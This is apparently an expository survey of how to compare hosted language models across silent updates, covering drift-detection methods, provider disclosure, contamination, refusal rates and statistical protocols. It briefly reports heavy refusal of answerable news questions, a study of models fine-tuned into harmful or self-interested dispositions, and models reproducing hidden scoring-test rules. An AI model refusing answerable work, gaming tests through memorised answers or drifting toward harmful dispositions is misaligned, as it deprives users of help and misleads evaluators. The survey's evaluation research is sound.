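Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability, which is what it can do, and its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argue that capabilities come mainly from the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheap and done regularly, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. An update within a generation is therefore more likely to change behaviour than capability.

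Chen and colleagues sent 50 easy programming problems to GPT-4 and submitted its replies directly to an online judge. The share that passed fell from 52 to 10 percent because in June GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, despite the instruction to return only code. When they removed the extra text, the share rose from 52 to 70 percent (from 26 problems to 35). These results don't suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, though the sample is too small to establish that it had improved.

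Other results in the revised paper moved in both directions. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of opinion-poll questions in March but 22.1 percent in June, when it tended to reply that it had no personal opinions. Its accuracy rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent when it was used in a program that looked up answers in Wikipedia. In at least one case from March, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the program could not read it because the reply was in the wrong format.

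Average scores can also understate how many answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9 percent of its answers changed, as did 27 percent of its answers to the opinion poll. When Chen and colleagues gave each version the poll twice, 2.8 percent of answers differed for March and 7.0 percent for June, so random variation explains only a small part of the change between versions.

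Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction doesn't help users much, since their prompts and programs may stop working either way. In their October 2023 slides, *Is ChatGPT is getting worse over time?*, they summarized the finding by saying that there was no evidence of lost capabilities, but that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit them.

A lack of evidence that a model lost a capability does not show that the model kept it. To show that GPT-4 could still count happy numbers in June, someone would have had to find a prompt that made it do so, and failing to find one would have proved little. The argument also doesn't cover cases where the provider points an alias to a newly trained model, since capabilities may then change too.

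A change in a model's behaviour can affect its results on style tests as much as a lost capability. GPT-5.5 failed most of ReDial's planning questions, even in standard English, unless it was asked to reason in writing. An update that made a model reason in writing less often on informal questions could widen the gap between dialect and standard English, even if the model understood the dialect as well as before.

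### Detecting a change from outside

Monitoring a service by repeatedly running the same benchmark gets expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They propose a much cheaper method that needs no benchmark.

Some services return, along with each token, the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. A token that is certain has a log-probability of 0, and less likely ones have lower, negative values. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the values for the top 5 to 20 candidates. The values vary slightly even between identical requests, because servers process requests in changing groups and on different machines. The tester therefore collects *N* replies in each of two periods and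 averages the values for each token. The test statistic is the mean distance between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) · Σ | ā_i(1) − ā_i(2) |

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared, and ā_i(1) and ā_i(2) are the averages for token *i* in the two periods. If three tokens average −0.4, −1.6 and −2.5 in the first period and −0.5, −1.3 and −2.7 in the second, then S = (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.2. To check whether S is more than noise, the tester pools all 2*N* replies, splits them at random into two equal groups many times, and computes S for each split. If very few random splits give an S as large as the original, the probabilities have probably changed.

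In a later paper, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a method for services that return only text. They call it B3IT, and it relies on inputs for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable reply. With scores z₁ and z₂ for the two tokens, the probability of the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

The temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. If the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. Suppose an update then raises z₁ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, P rises only from 50 to 50.25 percent, which is almost impossible to notice. At 0.001, P rises to more than 99.99 percent, so a service that used to give each of two replies half the time now almost always gives the same one. If the first token's score had already been 2 higher than the other, that token would have appeared every time at the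 low temperature, before and after the update.

To find these inputs, the tester sends many random ones, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows, and keeps those that produce more than one reply. If two tokens are exactly tied, three attempts have a 75% chance of producing both. For most of the services tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then samples each chosen input repeatedly to establish its usual mix of replies, and later samples it again to see whether the mix has changed. Each further check only requires sampling the chosen inputs again.

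Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in 2025, compares longer replies. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe it, the tester sends 25 prompts to two services, or to one service at two times, and collects several replies of 50 tokens to each. The similarity of two replies depends on how many positions they match in. If both sets come from the same system, a reply from one set should be about as similar to replies from the other set as to those from its own. The test measures any shortfall:

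MMD² = mean similarity within set 1 + mean similarity within set 2 − 2 × mean similarity across the sets

One of the sets of replies can come from a trusted reference, so a tester who runs an open-weight model locally can check whether a hosting company serves the same model. With a closed model, the only available references are replies from the same provider or from another host of the model.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared the methods by making 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, with changes ranging from one step of fine-tuning to the removal of all the weights. In the table, AUC is the chance that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

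| Method | Prompts | Needs | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Algebra questions from MMLU | 100 | Answer key | $332 | 0.878 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | Earlier or reference replies | $146 | 0.670 |

Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra test needed one in sixteen and model equality testing needed half. Log-probability tracking clearly costs less than the algebra test, but its overall advantage in detection is uncertain because the 95 percent ranges for their AUC overlap. Each test used only ten replies per prompt from each model, and more replies would presumably have helped the weaker methods. On the same altered models, B3IT performed about as well as log-probability tracking, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only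 method.

The cheap methods don't work on every service and can miss some changes. One needs log-probabilities, which only 164 (23 percent) of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned. B3IT works on more services, but only if they allow a low temperature and the search finds suitable inputs. Both methods test only the first token, so neither would detect an update that only made long replies end sooner. A provider could also recognise a test prompt and treat it differently. Above all, none of these methods can identify what has changed, because an update to the weights, a new system prompt and a different graphics chip can all trigger the same alarm.

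### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints from 10 providers, sending hourly requests for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's replies with those of the day before. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so they would not have counted updates with smaller effects.

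They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the providers. Two of the 37 occurred on free endpoints and also appeared on the paid versions of the same models. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because most of the endpoints served them. Open-weight endpoints also changed more often, about 1.1 times a year each compared with about 0.3 for closed ones, assuming that all the endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models and the rest served open-weight ones. The closed rate is based on only three changes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The results show that open weights guarantee a fixed version only to people who run the model themselves, because a company that hosts it can compress it or replace the software around it without changing the name.

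Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks AI and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the 37 suspected changes is therefore confirmed.

A detected change also does not necessarily affect accuracy. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer. Even when probabilities change, a model set to choose the most probable answer gives a different one only if another answer becomes more probable.

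Near-ties, where a small shift can change the answer, are probably more common on biblical or misspelt text, where models already make more errors. If so, a minor update could change many answers on restyled items while barely affecting accuracy on standard prose. Testing this would require running both sets of items before and after a detected change, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues did not do.

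### What a published result refers to

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, May 2026) argues that anyone who publishes a result about a hosted model makes two claims. The first is that a system behaved in a certain way when tested, and the second is that people who use the same name later will reach that system. If the second claim is false, the result may still be true, but nobody can tell which system it describes. When another team can't reproduce it, the cause may be an error in the original study, a difference in method or a change in the service. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

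Ristea and Mavroudis studied system_fingerprint, a code that OpenAI attaches to some replies and that is supposed to identify the server configuration behind each one. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes by sending the same request with the same settings to six model names. Four of the names were dated snapshots, and each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. Even for the most consistent snapshot, the most common code appeared in only 19 percent of replies.

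Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a dated name does not resolve to one stable configuration. That is correct if a configuration includes every detail of the servers, but their own definition of instability requires configurations that differ materially. The codes can't show whether these do, because OpenAI does not publish what the codes mean and a difference in hardware may never alter an answer. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 codes, yet log-probability tracking had found no change in it between June and December 2025. The two observation periods differ, and the tracking method would not distinguish a constant rotation among servers from ordinary noise. Even so, many of the codes probably mark differences too small to matter for a benchmark.

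The codes helped identify which snapshot the alias gpt-4o pointed to. The alias shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation. This check may stop working, because OpenAI has deprecated the field that contains the codes and left it out of its newer interface.

One remedy Ristea and Mavroudis consider is for a provider to run its models on secure hardware that signs each reply with proof of the exact configuration, but this is expensive and requires the provider's cooperation. Another is for outsiders to compare a model's new replies with a record of its typical ones, which needs no permission but gives only a probability that the system is the same.

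In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall scored how much providers disclose about updates. They covered nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosting services. They define a silent update as one that materially affects what users experience but has no public notice linking it to a version and a date.

| Practice | Developers (of 9) |
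|---|---|
| Offer dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Keep public release notes | 8 |
| Document a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publish a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Let outsiders verify that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 |
| Permit independent benchmarking in their terms of service | 3 |

Release notes cover new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. DeepSeek's notes, though, can be used to trace the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies that run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses at a given time, so a result from a provider's API may not apply to its chatbot.

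The same model name can also mean different things at different companies. Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Another host, Replicate, identifies every deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a researcher can record the code and later check whether the deployment has changed. Abraham and Bucknall infer that better disclosure is feasible and that other hosts choose not to provide it.

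Their study measures what companies disclose, not how often they make silent updates. One person did the scoring, although a second checked the evidence. The finding on benchmarking also depends on a broad reading of developers' terms. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright, but five other developers only restrict using their models to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall counted these clauses because a company could apply them to benchmarking. Developers are unlikely to enforce such terms against an academic who tests a model on dialect, but Abraham and Bucknall recommend explicit legal protection for this work.

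### Quality losses that Anthropic explained

Providers sometimes explain a change themselves. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's replies worse in August and early September of that year.

On August 5, a bug began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8 percent, to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others. A second bug occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply. A third, in the compiler that translates code for the company's chips, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, depending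 on unrelated factors such as which operations had run before.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside benchmark might easily have missed it too. In the early weeks, when 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, a test on 872 film reviews would have had about seven misrouted requests. Accuracy is unlikely to have fallen by more than a point, even if the misrouting made every one of those replies wrong. In the hour when the rate reached 16 percent, it could have affected about 140 reviews, and a researcher testing a new style then might have blamed the style for a drop in accuracy.

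Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot verify this, but the bugs show that quality can fall unintentionally and without a model update.

In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, to three changes in the product built around the model. On March 4, it had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model reasoned (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes*, 2026). On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning for the rest of a session. Anthropic said this "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On April 16, it added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse, and withdrew it four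 days later.

Anthropic's evaluations again did not reproduce the problem at first. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quoted one who still didn't trust that the company had fixed everything.

InfoQ reported that the weights and the API were unaffected, so a researcher who tested the same Claude models through the API during those weeks would have missed the worse results that people were getting in Claude Code.

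## How to compare closed models across versions

Testers can check whether a new version of a closed model copes better with unusual styles by giving the old and new versions the same questions and comparing how much each one's accuracy drops when the style changes. The drops can differ for reasons other than style, such as one version having memorised the test, declined more questions or reasoned for longer. Testers can control for some of these differences, but they have to plan for this while both versions are still available, because the older one may be withdrawn.

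### Test items in the training data

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measure contamination by subtracting a model's accuracy on paraphrased questions from its accuracy on the originals. Other researchers call the same difference an accuracy drop, so different teams may attribute the same result to memorisation or to poor robustness.

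To check their measure, Xiao and Cheng used results from small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Compared with the clean base model, training on the original questions widened the gap between original and paraphrased scores by an average of 18.7 points, and training on the paraphrases narrowed it by 9.1. The comparison with a clean model matters because paraphrasing can also make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, even clean models had a gap of about 21 points. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model because they have no clean copy of it.

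Suppose an old version's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent when the writing style changes. The new version is no better at the task, but its training data included a random 30 percent of the items, and it gets all of those right.

| What the new version memorised | Base accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 80 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Originals | 93 | 80 | 13 | 2.9 |
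| Rewrites | 90 | 86 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Both | 93 | 86 | 7 | 2.0 |

The new version can look more or less robust than the old one, depending on which items leaked into the training data. The film reviews and their biblical versions have been public since 2023, so any of the four rows could apply to a recent model. The example oversimplifies by assuming that memorising one wording doesn't help with the other. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) found that training on paraphrased questions also raised scores on the originals, at least in models that process both images and text.

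Benchmark contamination can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.8 points higher on average when its fine-tuning data included the six test benchmarks than when it did not.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers direct evidence that test questions have leaked into open-weight base models. The researchers gave four models a test question and let them keep writing after answering it. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers, although the prompt contained none of them. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the coding problems in HumanEval and 80 percent of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, but only 7 percent of MMLU. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from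 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. That correction is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without memorising them. But the search counted only exact matches, so it would have missed items that the model reproduced only loosely.

Exposure can also grow between versions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the same researchers checked whether models stated rules that appear only in the hidden scoring tests. An automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such a rule in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one.

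Xiao and Cheng found less reason to worry about rankings. Across 47 public models, rankings on the original questions and on paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, because most of the models seemed to have gained about equally from any contamination. Contamination matters more when comparing accuracy drops. In 5 percent of their cases, it differed from the norm by more than 3.5 points, which barely moves a model on a leaderboard but is larger than GPT-5.5's entire drop of 3.1 points on dialect questions. The 47 models are also from Llama 3's generation or earlier, so they provide little evidence about leaks in 2026.

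Memorisation doesn't explain every gap between wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases in which a model got the original question wrong and a paraphrase right, which suggests ordinary sensitivity to wording. To test for memorisation, a tester can write new questions in plain prose. If a version does much better on the published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, it has probably memorised some of the published ones. In Xiao and Cheng's data, this kind of check identified models trained on paraphrases that the comparison of originals and paraphrases had missed.

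### Training cut-offs that move

Wang and colleagues chose news questions from January 6 to March 10, 2023, because GPT-4 generally knew little about events after September 2021. They noted that later GPT versions might have learned about these events. If a version has, the questions test what it remembers, and a higher score doesn't measure how well it handles events it doesn't know about.

The same thing happens with slang, new abbreviations and other recent ways of writing. One could instead test each version on text from the months after its own cut-off, but then the items would differ between versions and might not be equally hard.

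Sorting models by whether a benchmark came out before or after their training doesn't help much either. When Xiao and Cheng tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, 9 of the benchmarks had no model old enough to rule out exposure. A larger collection of 69 models included a few that were old enough, but they were so much weaker than the rest that the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K changed sign with the method of averaging. Newer models tend to be both more capable and more exposed, so dates alone can't separate the two effects.

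### Refusals

Ordinary accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so Wang and colleagues also reported how often each model refused and how accurate it was when it answered. The table gives their results for the 263 news questions from 2023 and the drops on 855 questions about 2020, a year that both models' training data should have covered.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions (%) | 44.49 | 20.15 |
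| Refused (%) | 35.74 | 72.62 |
| Accuracy on answered questions (%) | 69.23 | 73.61 |
| Drop from 2020, all questions (points) | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Drop from 2020, answered questions (points) | 18.1 | 17.2 |

GPT-3.5 looks more than twice as accurate as GPT-4 on all questions, but GPT-4 is more accurate when each model is scored only on the questions it answered. The ranking by accuracy drop also reverses.

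GPT-4's lead of 4 points is weak evidence that it was better. It answered only 72 questions, compared with 169 for GPT-3.5, which leaves a margin of error of about 12 points either way. GPT-4 may also have answered only the easier questions. Comparing the two on questions that both answered would be fairer, but requires the results for each question.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. GPT-3.5 gave 117 right and 52 wrong answers, and GPT-4 gave 53 right and 19 wrong. If a refusal counts as zero, GPT-4 scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.9 times the credit for a right one.

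Refusals also depend on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues added "I don't know" to the options, GPT-4's accuracy on the 2020 questions fell by 17 points, while GPT-3.5's fell by less than 4.

In a style test, a model version that labels garbled sentences unclear would have a larger accuracy drop than one that guesses, even if both could interpret them equally well. Testers should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for the original and rewritten texts.

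### Reasoning, prompts and unreadable answers

How much a model reasons can change the result of a comparison even when its parameters are the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether the model had become more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, but with reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until that share exceeded three-quarters.

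Kaplan didn't study style, but the same problem arises when two versions use different reasoning settings. For example, Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so their result can't fairly be compared with that of a later version at its default setting. A fairer comparison would test both versions with reasoning off, if possible, and again at a higher setting. But "medium" may mean more computation in one version than in another, so it helps to record the number of reasoning tokens too.

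A prompt refined on the old version favours that version. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an earlier study by Ma, Yang and Kästner, which found that unannounced updates frequently made existing prompts work less well. To reduce this bias, the tester can write several prompts before trying either version and average the results. The error bars should also include the variation between prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors in two applications were 53 to 70 percent too small when they ignored sources of variation such as prompt wording and the choice of judge model.

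A version may also give the right answer in a form that the scoring program can't read, as GPT-4 did in June 2023 when it put formatting marks around its code. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) warns that a model that reasons at length can run past a tester's time limit and appear to have failed. If a version reasons longer about biblical sentences than about plain ones, a time limit would lower its measured accuracy even if every finished answer were right. Testers can guard against these problems by counting unreadable and unfinished replies separately and reading a sample of them.

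### Ceilings

GPT-4 misclassified 49 of the 872 original film reviews and 147 of their biblical-style rewrites at p = 0.6. A newer version could therefore correct at most 49 errors on the originals but up to 147 on the rewrites. Almost any general improvement would shrink the drop in accuracy between the two, even if the new version handled style no better.

Harder items leave more room for improvement in both styles. A third model should select the harder items, because choosing them by the results of the versions under test would bring back the selection effect that inflated the dialect losses Pan and colleagues reported.

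Some easy items can be dropped. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that items on which two models always agree add nothing to a test of whether one is worse. They cut MMLU-Pro nearly in half while keeping most of the items on which the models differed. The shortened test can still show which model is better, but its scores no longer estimate accuracy on the full test.

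### Models that nobody can rerun

If a comparison is planned too late, the provider may have already retired the older version. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for named models. They found 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models. In 42 percent of these uses, the provider had retired the model before publication or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

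Wolfrath and colleagues also compiled retirement dates from the providers' notices as of July 2026. Studies of style and wording have used several of the models they list.

| Model | Retirement date | Study that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 28, 2025 | Roussinov and colleagues (genre) |
| Claude 3 Opus | January 5, 2026 | Roussinov and colleagues (genre) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 1, 2026 | Hua and colleagues (as judge) |
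| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | October 23, 2026 | Wang and colleagues (film reviews) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | October 23, 2026 | Zhou and colleagues (dialect) |
| GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 | Romanou and colleagues (typos) |
| GPT-4o | None announced | Lin and colleagues (dialect) |

The list groups snapshots under one model name, so the exact March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have become unavailable earlier than listed. A study can also lose access to the model it uses as a judge, as with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

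Open-weight models can disappear from a hosting service too. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, four of the eight model variants tested were no longer available from the service a month later. One was Gemma 3 12B. A local copy may not behave exactly like the hosted one, but anyone can still download the model. For this reason, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) suggests adding open models to studies of commercial ones.

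### The difference between two accuracy drops

Once both versions have answered the same items in both styles, the quantity of interest is the difference between their accuracy drops. Let *o* be 1 if a version gets the original right and 0 otherwise, and let *r* be the same for the rewrite. With the old version as 1 and the new one as 2, the difference for item *i* is

Δ_i = (o_1i − r_1i) − (o_2i − r_2i)

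If the old version gets an item right only in the original wording and the new one gets it right in both, Δ_i is 1. The average of Δ_i over all *n* items is the old version's accuracy drop minus the new one's, so a positive average means that the new version loses less. Its standard error is

SE = SD(Δ_i) / √n

where SD is the standard deviation across items. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times the standard error. With 872 items and an assumed standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.7 points and the margin is about 3.3 points.

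A standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds roughly to Δ_i being 1 or −1 for a quarter of the items and 0 for the rest. Treating the published accuracies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on original and biblical reviews as four independent results would give a standard deviation of 0.73 and a margin of 4.8 points. But the results aren't independent, because an item that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends calculating differences item by item, which cancels out much of the shared difficulty. GPT-4's drop on the biblical reviews was about 14 points smaller than GPT-3.5's, which is well outside either margin.

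Later versions differ by much less. The table shows how many items a test needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference in drops at the usual 5 percent significance level, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.5.

| True difference in drops (points) | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 785 |
| 3 | 2,180 |
| 2 | 4,906 |
| 1 | 19,622 |

With 872 film reviews, the smallest difference that a test would detect this reliably is 4.7 points.

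Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out random variation in the answers. In Miller's example, asking twice reduces the variance of a score by a third, and asking six times reduces it by five-ninths. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be told apart if we ignore that they answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

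Some testers try to avoid random variation by setting the temperature to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the results vary more from question to question. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers, as Kübler and colleagues point out, because small rounding differences can still change a reply.

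### McNemar's test

A simpler question is whether a single version loses accuracy at all when the style changes. McNemar's test answers it using only the items whose result changed. As in the flip rate, *lost* counts the items that went from right to wrong, and *gained* counts the reverse. If the style made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

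(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

When there are enough changes, one compares this statistic with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, where a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. With only a few changes, one can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent on 100 items. If the new version lost 10 items and gained none, the exact probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance is 0.002. If it lost 20 and gained 10, the probability is 0.10, and the same 10-point drop is not significant. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided form of the test to compare a model with a compressed copy of itself. In one case, they found that a loss of 0.79 points across several benchmarks was very unlikely to be due to chance.

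Running McNemar's test on each version separately can't show that the versions differ. The old version's loss might be just large enough to be significant and the new version's just too small, even though the two losses are nearly equal. Comparing the versions requires Δ_i.

### Ten rewrites of one sentence

The film-review test has 8,720 rewritten sentences, ten for each of 872 originals. If a tester treats them as 8,720 independent items, the margin in the earlier example shrinks from 3.3 points to about 1. That is far too small, because the ten rewrites of a sentence are not independent. A model is likely to get a sarcastic review wrong in several styles, and all ten comparisons use the same answer to the original, so one chance error in that answer counts ten times.

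The usual correction divides the number of items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of rewrites per original and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten rewrites and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 8,720 sentences carry about as much information as 1,585 independent ones. The margin is then about 2.5 points.

A tester can avoid estimating ρ by averaging Δ_i over the ten rewrites of each sentence and then calculating the standard error from the 872 averages. Kaplan applies the same principle to 30 questions in six wordings each, treating the 180 versions as 30 independent units. The correction can be large even without rewrites. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage.

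Testing many styles or models also makes false positives more likely. If two versions were equally robust in ten styles and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40 percent chance of at least one difference significant at the 5 percent level. In *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad problems, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points lower on rephrased problems, with a margin of error of 3.6, but the drop was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 12 models. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections, calculates standard errors for grouped items and estimates how many items a test needs.

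### A protocol for two versions

A comparison that deals with most of these problems would look like this:

1. Choose a dated snapshot of each version and record every setting, including the system prompt and reasoning effort.
2. Write new items in plain prose, and have people rewrite them in the test style. Other people then answer both versions of each item without the answer key, and the tester drops items on which they disagree. Nobody publishes the items before testing ends.
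3. Decide on the number of items, the main measure and at least three or four prompts before looking at any results.
4. Run both versions in the same week, alternating between them and between original and rewritten items, so that a fault in the service affects all four conditions about equally.
5. Ask each question several times, and include two full runs of one version on the originals. Kaplan calls a comparison of a model with itself a null test. It should show no difference beyond chance, and if it does, something is wrong with the set-up.
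6. Score all replies with the same program, and count refusals and unreadable replies separately.
7. Run an open-weight model on the same items from a saved copy, with fixed software and settings.
8. Keep every full reply with its date, settings and any version code that the service returned.

Researchers can use stored replies to correct a scoring error after the old version has gone, but not to find out how that version would have answered new questions. The open-weight control helps when the questions change. Suppose the old version loses 12 points on a set of rewrites in 2026 and the control loses 10. In 2028, the new version loses 9 points on a fresh set and the control loses 7. The control hasn't changed, so the second set must be about 3 points easier for it. If the second set is also that much easier for the closed models, it accounts for the new version's apparent 3-point gain.

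A few published items from an older test are also useful, because a version that does unusually well on them but not on the fresh items has probably been exposed to the old test.

### Confounds that survive the protocol

Testing on new items can't show how familiar each version already was with the test style, so a gain on biblical English or dialect may not carry over to another unfamiliar style.

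Even with a dated snapshot, providers can change the software around the model without notice. Alternating requests between the two styles spreads the effects of such changes evenly over both, but the system people use a month later may still differ from the one tested.

Reasoning effort remains hard to equalise because providers define the settings. Fresh items also stay fresh only for a while, because the tester has to send them to the provider. Whether a later version could be trained on them depends on the provider's terms and on whether the provider follows them. The open-weight control corrects for changes in item difficulty only if they affect the open-weight and closed models about equally, and the two models' training text may have been very different.

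### Testing an update before adopting it

A company that uses a closed model has a narrower question than a researcher, namely whether the new version still works for its own users. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies test each update before switching to it, as they would a new version of a software library. Software engineers call this regression testing.

Their proposal has three parts. A "production contract" lists what the model must do, with measurable limits. The test suite groups prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A "compatibility gate" then compares the results in each group with the limits and triggers a review if any group fails. For a programming assistant, for example, the contract might require that more than 95 percent of database code passes its tests, that all structured output is correctly formatted, and that there are no security violations. Testing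 each group separately stops a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. A service with many dialect speakers could put their messages in a separate group.

Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Results for database and authentication tasks were fairly stable across the models, while results for tasks with structured output varied more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they suggest may be due to a silent change to the model. It could equally be chance, since identical prompts gave varying results in their repeated runs. They also used Claude's web interface, which offers no fixed snapshots.

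They acknowledge that they set their limits by intuition, and choosing better ones is difficult. Suppose a model puts its output in the right format 99 percent of the time, and the gate requires a perfect score on 100 prompts. The model will fail 63 percent of the time, even if it has not changed. A looser limit of 95 percent would almost always let it through, but more than nine times out of ten it would also pass a new version that makes errors three times as often.
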